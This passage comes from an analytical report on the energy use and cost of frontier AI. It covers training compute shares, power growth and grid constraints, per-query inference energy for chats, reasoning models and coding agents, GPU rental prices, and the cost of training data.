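| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

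On these figures, a company's research uses between four and ten times as much chip time as its final runs. The multiple for electricity is probably somewhat smaller, because research chips sit idle more often, between experiments or after a failed job, and an idle server draws only about a fifth of its peak power. The multiple for operations would be smaller still, because an idle chip performs no operations.

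Applying OpenAI's tenfold ratio to the estimated 246 million GPU-hours for Grok 4 gives about 2.5 billion GPU-hours, more than twice what Colossus 1 could have delivered by the release. Either xAI spent a much larger share of its compute on final runs than OpenAI did, or it had many chips elsewhere, or the estimate for Grok 4 is too high.

Better data may become available. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier developers report how they allocate their compute, as one of three public measures of the pace of AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own metrics, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor them. Until other developers publish similar data, even the basic split of compute is disputable. In August 2025 Epoch AI described AI's power demand as divided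 about equally between training, experiments and inference. That is hard to reconcile with final runs taking only a tenth of OpenAI's research spending, unless "training" covers much more than final runs. The later figures deserve more weight because two of the three rest on audited company documents.

### How fast the power is growing

The power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2025 study with EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Two things kept power from growing as fast: chips did about 40% more operations per joule each year, and runs lasted 26–50% longer. With middling values:

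4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.3

A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs less power but saves no energy. The energy used by the largest runs has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4), while their power has roughly doubled each year.

Data centers have kept pace. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. In its companion series, computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for chips.

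In late May 2026 the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equivalent to 760,000 H100s. It could supply the 246 million H100-hours estimated for Grok 4 in two weeks, and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four days. If most Claude models use fewer operations than that, the largest sites already have far more capacity than such runs need. Their owners must want the extra capacity for bigger runs, experiments or serving customers.

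Epoch AI and EPRI projected that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. A 100-day run at the low end would consume 9,600 GWh, about 30 times the Grok 4 estimate. The upper end assumes that developers lengthen their runs by only 10–20% a year, because they don't want to wait long for a model when methods change so quickly, and make up the difference with more chips. But Epoch AI and EPRI acknowledge that this reluctance to wait could equally slow the growth in compute. Their forecast also assumes that compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, which is hard to check because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lean towards the low end.

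Forecasts for the whole industry have risen. The 2025 study described more than 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030 as plausible. A year later, Ostrovsky estimated that capacity could reach up to 100 GW if the trend continues, not far below the average of 120 GW that all American industry used in 2025. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects that data centers of all kinds will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. Its range for 2030 demand is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

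### Whether the grid can keep up

Epoch AI's researchers expect power supply to keep up with demand. In the summary of a December 2025 newsletter on America's AI power problem, Anson Ho and colleagues call power less of a bottleneck than people think. The main argument, given by Ostrovsky, is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay well over the usual price for power. The Grok 4 estimate supports this. At the 8 to 20 cents per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, 310 GWh would cost $25–62 million, at most an eighth of the run's estimated total cost.

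A company willing to pay that much doesn't have to wait for the grid. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky points out that American generation and real electricity prices both stayed flat for decades. This suggests that nobody needed more power, so the flat generation is little evidence of how fast the country could add it. The existing grid also has slack outside peak hours. If data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the grid could free up 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

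A single site's power supply has a physical limit, since the largest American power plant generates about 7 GW. Developers could get around this by spreading a training run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

Analysts who follow the grid are more worried. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculates that the grid's room for new demand, after meeting its own peaks and keeping a reserve, is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. In 2025, PJM, the country's largest grid, failed to buy enough future capacity to cover projected demand, though Works in Progress,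 in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, considers delivering power to the right place a more basic problem than generating it. The insurance broker Howden puts growth in data center demand at 19% a year and growth in the grid at 2%, according to Arshad (2026) in *A 'mismatch in timing'*.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis forecasts trouble for data centers connected to the grid, while Epoch AI expects developers to build their own generators. Both could be right, in which case a grid shortage would make power more expensive and more polluting without stopping many training runs. The record site's ten-month doubling time suggests that the best-funded developers have found enough power so far.

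The money argument is weaker against obstacles that a higher bid can't quickly remove. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Politics has added to these obstacles. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia judged that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity might never have been built anyway, since developers often plan more than they finish. The 191 GW is also nearly twice what Ostrovsky's trend would require for American AI by 2030, so the industry could lose a good part of it and still stay on the trend.

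Power constraints seem more likely to delay larger training runs than to stop them. The power used by the largest runs grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, so a developer whose site opens a year late falls behind the trend by that factor, even if it eventually gets all the power it wanted. The low end of the 2030 projection, 4 GW, matches multi-gigawatt sites that companies had announced by 2025. The high end, 16 GW, would require training a single model across several such sites, all finished on time.

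## What running the models consumes

Answering a typical chat message uses about a third of a watt-hour. A coding agent that spends half an hour fixing a bug can use tens or even thousands of times as much, depending on how the operator runs it.

### Reading, writing and waiting for memory

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in a cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the conversation's cache from memory again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

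Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Generating 1,000 tokens requires reading them 1,000 times, which takes 0.87 seconds, but the arithmetic for one user would take the rack only about 1.5 milliseconds.

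Operators deal with this by batching, or generating the next token for many users during a single pass over the parameters. In Epoch AI's example, a batch of 87 users takes about 0.91 seconds, or 10 milliseconds of rack time each. With 870 users it takes 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds each. Beyond that point arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. These are theoretical speeds. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with real tests, chips achieved about 65% of the peak for arithmetic and 30% for memory.

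*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) metered the energy use of a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. When the load rose from 1 request per second to 16, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens but drew only 16% more power, so the energy per output token fell from 3.0 joules to 0.92. When the same server handled one mathematics problem at a time, each token took about 30 joules.

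Operators need enough servers for the busiest hour of the day, plus some spares in case of failures, and these servers draw power even when idle. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) multiplies its totals by 1.31 to cover uneven demand, spare servers and networking.

### A chat reply

Google has published the best-documented figure for a real product. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 Wh, including the AI chips, the servers around them, idle machines and data center overhead.

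Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft reached a similar figure without access to Google's data. They took published speeds for three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters, assumed fully loaded H100 servers drawing about 70% of their rated power, and added cooling and electrical losses. The estimated median was 0.31 Wh per query, for answers with a median length of 300 tokens, and half of queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining what that includes.

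The 10<sup>14</sup> operations in a chatbot's reply would take 0.09 Wh at the energy per operation calculated earlier for training. Most of the gap between that and 0.3 Wh probably comes from chips waiting for data from memory, since training keeps their arithmetic units much busier.

Higher figures often come from tests without batching. Oviedo and colleagues adjust results from the AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, to 8-bit numbers and estimate about 1 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. Tests that simulate a busy service give 0.04 to 0.05 Wh for the same model. The widely repeated estimate of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query dates from 2023 and also assumes no batching.

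Epoch AI's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot is about twice the other figures, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky doesn't break the figure down. But if a company used as much energy on development as on serving, and divided the development energy among queries in proportion to the compute each took, a reply that took 0.3 Wh to serve would count as 0.6 Wh.

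### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, often using thousands of tokens. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.9 Wh for a query with a median of 5,000 output tokens, about 13 times their figure for a chat reply. Their estimate may be too low because they assume the last token takes no more energy to generate than the first.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that tokens late in a long answer take more energy than early ones. They metered the GPUs of busy servers running 86 open-weight models, and let four of the models write up to 128,000 tokens. In those runs, each token in the last stretch took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first 8,000. A long answer fills memory with its cache, so the server can process fewer answers at once. The number of answers in progress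 fell by 63–81%, while GPU power fell by at most 22%.

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching reasoning on barely changed the energy per token. Their server worked on one problem at a time, so reasoning could not reduce the batch size.

Across 44 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, Yang and Armour found that reasoning used 3.7 times as much energy on average. The median gain in score on their set of benchmarks was 4.5 points, but scores fell in eight of the 44 comparisons, partly because the models reached their token limit before finishing. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware.

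Agents also use energy and compute to handle the context they carry from step to step. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, and each step requires another call to the model with the history so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites usage data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, in which the median request carried 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens of output. A chat request carries around 1,000 tokens of context. About 63,000 of the agent's 68,000 tokens were already cached, so the model did not have to process them again. But the cache still occupies memory, and the chips have to read it for each new token.

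Using a model of inference, Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts processed from scratch, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

Luo and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of an agent's energy use. They had Qwen3.8-27B attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, as much as about 2,700 chat replies at 0.31 Wh each. That is equivalent to running the server for 35 minutes at its average draw of 1.4 kW. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and 150 watts while it waited for commands to finish, but the CPUs stayed busy throughout.

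Few commercial agents can waste that much energy, because a company would fill the GPUs with other customers' requests during the waits. The energy per token implies that each task produced about 51,000 output tokens. Those tokens would take 13 Wh on the fully loaded server, which uses 0.92 joules per token. That leaves out the energy needed to process the long context, so the true figure for a 27-billion-parameter model in a busy data center is probably above 13 Wh and well below 830 Wh, and a larger model would use more.

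Energy use also depends on how developers organize the agents. In a comparison of software-engineering workflows, *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that a single agent used 1.2 times as much energy as a model without an agent loop, and a group of agents used 6.4 times as much. The set-ups that used more energy rarely did better overall.

### Why the figures disagree

A published figure for energy per query depends on what the measurement covered, how busy the machine was, and what counted as a query. The table lists the main estimates and what each one covers.

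| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini text prompt, median | 0.24 Wh | Whole facility, including idle machines |
| Chat reply, large open-weight model | 0.31 Wh | Loaded servers and building overheads |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | Serving, plus a share of development |
| Long reasoning reply | 3.9 Wh | Loaded servers and building overheads |
| Competition problem, per correct answer | 1.5–50 Wh | GPUs only, fully batched |
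| Competition problem, per attempt | 87 Wh | Whole server, one request at a time |
| Coding-agent task | 830 Wh | Whole server, one request at a time |

The two rows for competition mathematics differ mostly because of batching. The 87 Wh attempt produced about 10,500 tokens. When fully loaded, the same server would use under 3 Wh to generate them. Differences in metering have a smaller effect. Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy, and Google's total is about 1.7 times the energy of its active AI chips alone.

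Energy use also depends on the hardware. When Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of machine, the energy used ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of their reference GPU.

The median energy per query is a poor basis for estimating a company's electricity use, because a few very long answers pull the mean well above the median. Google's 0.24 Wh and Oviedo and colleagues' 0.31 Wh are both medians. Multiplying 0.31 Wh by a billion queries gives 0.31 GWh, but Oviedo and colleagues' own total is 0.73 GWh. The factor of 1.31 for idle servers and networking explains part of the difference, and the long answers explain the rest.

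### Spreading the training energy over the queries

Training energy per query depends almost entirely on how many people use the model. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. A model that received that much traffic for a year would answer about 910 billion queries, and 310 GWh, the estimate for training Grok 4, would add 0.34 Wh to each:

310 × 10<sup>9</sup> Wh ÷ (2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 365) ≈ 0.34 Wh

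With 100 million queries a day, the training share would be 8.5 Wh, far more than the reply itself.

The same division shows when inference overtakes the final training run:

| Type of request | Energy each | Requests that use 310 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, median | 0.31 Wh | 1 trillion |
| Chat reply, mean with idle capacity | 0.73 Wh | 420 billion |
| Mix with 10% long reasoning replies | 1.7 Wh | 180 billion |
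| Long reasoning reply | 3.9 Wh | 79 billion |
| Coding-agent task, batched | 13 Wh | 24 billion |

At ChatGPT's traffic, using the mean, inference would have used more energy than training after about 170 days if all the queries were ordinary chats. If one in ten were a long reasoning query, it would take 73 days.

Each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in inference, so inference will have used more operations than the final training run once the model has processed over three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is 47 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, though much of that was probably cached input.

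A larger model needs less text to reach the same performance but uses more operations on every token it serves. A developer expecting heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more text, even if that makes training less efficient. As a result, some of the text used in frontier training runs reflects a business decision rather than the minimum the models needed to learn.

### Development and serving at the large labs

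The final training run is only a small part of development, so OpenAI's whole compute budget gives a better comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they used around 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and experiments and other development used about 45%.

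OpenAI's power capacity also suggests that ordinary chats are a small part of inference. Capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, averaging about 1.1 GW if it grew at a steady rate. If half of that served inference and ran at full load all year, it would have used 4,800 GWh. At 0.73 Wh each, 2.5 billion chats a day would use about 670 GWh a year, or 14% of that total. Actual consumption was below capacity, but even if it was only 60% of capacity, chats would account for less than a quarter of inference energy. Reasoning, coding agents, images, video and business customers probably used most of the rest.

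Comparable splits for other companies are scarce. Google attributed about three fifths of its machine-learning energy to inference in a 2022 paper, but the paper predates Google's chatbot, and the total included much smaller models.

### Global AI power

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling. Actual consumption was lower, partly because some of the chips weren't running yet. Epoch AI thinks that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

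Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 GW. AI only reached 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so it must have used less than the 263 TWh, or 54% of the total, that 30 GW would use in a full year.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, so power has probably grown about 1.9-fold. At that rate, 30 GW at the end of 2025 would become roughly 55 GW by the end of 2026.

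The leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI, now SpaceXAI) together had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than half of the total in operation. Other companies, and other parts of Google and Meta, used the rest for things like recommending posts, choosing advertisements and running open-weight models. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, and some forecasters expect each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

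### Cheaper answers, higher consumption

The cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has been falling rapidly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the cost of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

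Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 750-fold fall in price, or about 80-fold a year. The overall trend is much slower, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year.

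Neither rate measures how much better models have become at learning. Prices also fall when chips improve, when operators batch more requests, and when companies accept thinner margins. But energy per task seems to have fallen at a similar pace. The IEA estimates a decline of tenfold or more a year, and Google reports that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year.

Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task really fell tenfold for every kind of task, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. Part of that growth comes from new users, but existing users also ask for more. Most people choose a better model over last year's performance at a thirteenth of the price, and many now give agents jobs they would never have given a chatbot. The IEA says that reasoning, agents and video can use hundreds or thousands of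 times as much energy per request as a simple text reply.

Oviedo and colleagues calculate how these trends can cancel out. A billion ordinary chats a day use 0.73 GWh. If a tenth of them become long reasoning queries, that rises to 1.7 GWh, and the efficiency gains they consider realistic bring it down to 0.8 GWh. They also warn of a rebound effect, in which cheaper answers lead people to use more of them. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this is already happening: the number of tokens processed worldwide has been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them grows only 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Smaller models can make up some of the difference, but as long as demand grows faster than supply, operators have good reason to keep new chips running.

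## The compute bill and the data bill

Renting an H100 for a day costs around $50, of which only a few dollars is for electricity. AI developers spend much more on compute than on data, partly because they got most of their training text for free. They also use some of that compute to generate more data, so part of the compute bill is also spending on data.

### The price of a GPU-day

To estimate the cost of training Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rents for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, or $46 to $53 a day. It also assumed that electricity costs 8 to 20 cents per kWh, so the 31 kWh used per GPU each day would cost $2.50 to $6. Rental prices normally include power, so electricity makes up 5% to 13% of the rental price.

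An H100 uses about as much electricity as an American household. Renting the chip for a year costs about $18,000, of which electricity accounts for between $900 and $2,200. The rest pays for the chip, its server and network, the building, and the owner's profit. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts GPUs and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data center. Free electricity would make a GPU-day at most 13% cheaper, while raising utilization from 30% to 40% would cut the cost of each operation by 25%. Developers therefore have more reason to save chip time than energy.

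Rental prices have risen since Epoch AI made its estimate. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand rental costs more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of $2 to $12 an hour and a median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for blocks of H100 time reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

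| H100 rental | Per hour | Per GPU-day | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $41 | 6–15% |
| Epoch AI's range for Grok 4 | $1.90–2.20 | $46–53 | 5–13% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $56 | 4–11% |
| On-demand median, late 2026 | $3.39 | $81 | 3–8% |
| Amazon, reserved block | $5.97 | $143 | 2–4% |

The contract price is the best guide to what a large developer pays, since large developers don't rent tens of thousands of chips by the hour for months. Its rise is surprising because newer chips do several times as much work per dollar, which should make old ones cheaper. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI companies with newly raised capital competing for whatever GPUs were available.

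### Two ways to price Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, the median from each of two methods. The first multiplies 246 million H100-hours by the rental price. The second assumes that xAI owns the chips, and adds the cost of electricity to an estimate of the value the chips lost during the training run as better hardware came out.

Both methods start from the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. If the true number were a third of the estimate, either method would give a cost of roughly $160 million; if it were three times the estimate, the cost would be roughly $1.5 billion. The agreement does suggest that about $2 an hour was a fair price for H100 time in 2025. At the March 2026 contract price, the same run would cost about $580 million.

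The ownership method comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, who used it to cost the largest training runs since 2016. They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, in line with the improvement in new chips. For every $10,000 of hardware, that comes to about 37 cents an hour at first:

$10,000 × 0.14 × ln 10 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.37

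The 0.14 is the yearly improvement in orders of magnitude, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. On this basis GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. A developer has to raise the full purchase price but can reuse the chips for other work.

In their data, cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high as the ownership method, but for Grok 4 the two matched, possibly because rental margins shrank between the two estimates. In a shortage like that of early 2026, the ownership method can overstate costs, because it assumes that chips steadily lose value when their market price may be rising.

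Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, a mid-2025 run would have cost about $310 million. Grok 4 cost more than that, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 were far below the trend for their year. Their ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is equivalent to 2.9 million GPU-days, which would cost $130–155 million at Epoch AI's rental prices. Even with the heavy use of slow reinforcement learning considered earlier, the cost would stay below $400 million.

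### Chips, staff and electricity

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost, including experiments and researchers' pay, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

| Share of development cost | Including staff equity | Excluding staff equity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Electricity | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Researchers at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, so the staff share of development cost depends heavily on how equity is counted. The estimated staff shares are also probably too high for a developer today, because Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, whereas Denain and Wu's later figures imply that research budgets are four to ten times spending on final runs.

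Newer company accounts put compute at more than half of all spending. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai. These are the shares of total expenses in Epoch AI's breakdown:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
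| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports of projections made in December 2025, and Anthropic's prospectus has since provided better figures. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, with revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Its total costs were therefore about $12.7 billion, and compute made up 58% of them rather than the 70% in the column. The two sources' compute figures differ by less than a tenth. Most of the gap in total costs comes from other expenses, probably because the projections left out items such as depreciation and some stock-based pay.

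Compute's share of Anthropic's costs was a little lower in the second quarter of 2026, at about 53%. That estimate uses the $5.6 billion of compute costs and $11.6 billion of revenue that Tully reports, and the $974 million operating profit that Parekh (2026) gives in *AI*. If electricity makes up 5–13% of the price of compute, as it does for a rented H100, it accounts for roughly 3–7% of Anthropic's costs, close to the range Cottier and colleagues found for much smaller projects.

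These accounts also put an upper limit on what the companies spent on data. At MiniMax and Z.ai, R&D compute cost more than staff and everything else combined, so it must have cost more than data. Anthropic spent about $5.3 billion in 2025 on everything other than compute, including salaries, marketing, legal costs and data. Its data bill was therefore smaller than its total compute bill, unless the accounts include some data under compute. That limit is too high to show whether data cost less than the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models.

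### What it would cost to write the training data

"The cost of data" can mean what developers pay for it, what it would cost to hire people to write it, or the price of the next example that would improve a model. Developers pay almost nothing for the text in a typical pretraining run. Hiring people to write the same text would cost billions of dollars. One more page of ordinary web text is worth very little to a developer that already has trillions of words.

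Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of hiring people to write the data. They argue that developers ought to compensate the people whose writing they use, and they wanted a figure that critics could not call inflated. They assumed that someone writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think, do research or edit, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That makes the price of a word about a fifth of a cent:

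$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021

At that rate, an academic paper costs $11 to write, a novel $150 and a textbook $642. Kandpal and Raffel applied the rate to the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the result with each model's training cost, estimated using the method of Cottier and colleagues. Writing the data would have cost more than training the model in every case, typically by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The factor was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above the range given in their abstract.

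Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions are low, as they intended. At about a fifth of a cent per word, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing, or about 80 cents a word. At *Britannica*'s cost per word, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost almost $9 trillion.

The ratio of data cost to compute cost mostly reflects the size of the model. The data for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would cost about the same to write, but their training runs did not:

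| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Cost of writing it | $24 billion | $25 billion |
| Final run, at $2.05 per GPU-hour | $5.7 million | $63 million |
| Ratio | about 4,000 | about 400 |

DeepSeek's ratio is ten times as high because its model used far less compute on each token. The ratio rises when a developer trains more cheaply and falls when it wastes compute, even if the amount of human writing stays the same. The two costs would be equal only for a model with about 190 trillion active parameters, assuming the 6*ND* rule and the H100 prices and 40% utilization used here. No plausible change in chip prices would reverse the result for the models in the study.

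Replacement cost is still a poor guide to the data's market value. People wrote most of the text for other reasons, and many of them got something for it at the time, such as a salary, book royalties or an answer on a forum. Nobody would pay to recreate all of it, since web text contains a lot of repetition and junk. A developer who had to buy every word would choose carefully and buy much less. For some ordinary prose, the cheapest replacement is now text from another model, though that model first had to learn from human writing.

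Unlike the compute spent on a training run, the same text can also be reused for any number of models. If 64 developers shared the cost of a common dataset equally, GPT-4's ratio would fall from 300 to about 5. Kandpal and Raffel's denominator also covers only the training run. Counting ten times as much compute, to include research at OpenAI's 2024 proportion, would lower the ratio further, to about a half. These assumptions favor a low ratio because they split the cost of data among developers but charge each one for all of its own research. Even so, they show how much the ratio depends on which costs are counted and how they are shared.

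These objections don't refute Kandpal and Raffel's ethical argument, because an unpaid writer may deserve compensation whatever the market price. Their estimate also shows why developers have had little reason to economize on text. If DeepSeek had faced a $24 billion bill for data and a $6 million bill for compute, it would have spent many times more on compute to get by with less data. Since scraped text was nearly free, the amount developers use partly reflects its price and is weaker evidence of the minimum a model needs.

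### What developers pay for data

Publishers and platforms including Reuters, Wiley and Reddit have sold licenses to AI developers, but Kandpal and Raffel found that most of the people who wrote the training text received nothing. Lawsuits have made some training text more expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* calls this the largest copyright settlement in American history. At Kandpal and Raffel's figure of $150 a novel, the settlement would pay for writing ten million novels. It resolves a dispute over pirated copies, so it is not a price for permission to train.

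The larger market is for work that experts produce to order. Data companies hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and researchers to write tasks and example answers and to judge AI outputs. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives examples such as turning old documents into polished Word files and drafting realistic securities filings, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

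Mercor, one of the largest sellers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid around two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

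The contractors' share comes to about $410 million in six months. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation in 2023. At the top of that range, Mercor's payments would buy about 8 million hours, or 8,000 people working full time for those six months. Lawyers and doctors probably earn more, which would mean fewer hours. Developers pay these prices even though they already have trillions of words that cost them almost nothing, so they evidently expect more from a carefully chosen task than from another million words of web text.

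Developers also buy RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might contain a copy of a shopping website, a list of tasks, and a program that checks whether the model completed them. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that copying websites takes a lot of routine software engineering, which labs have often outsourced.

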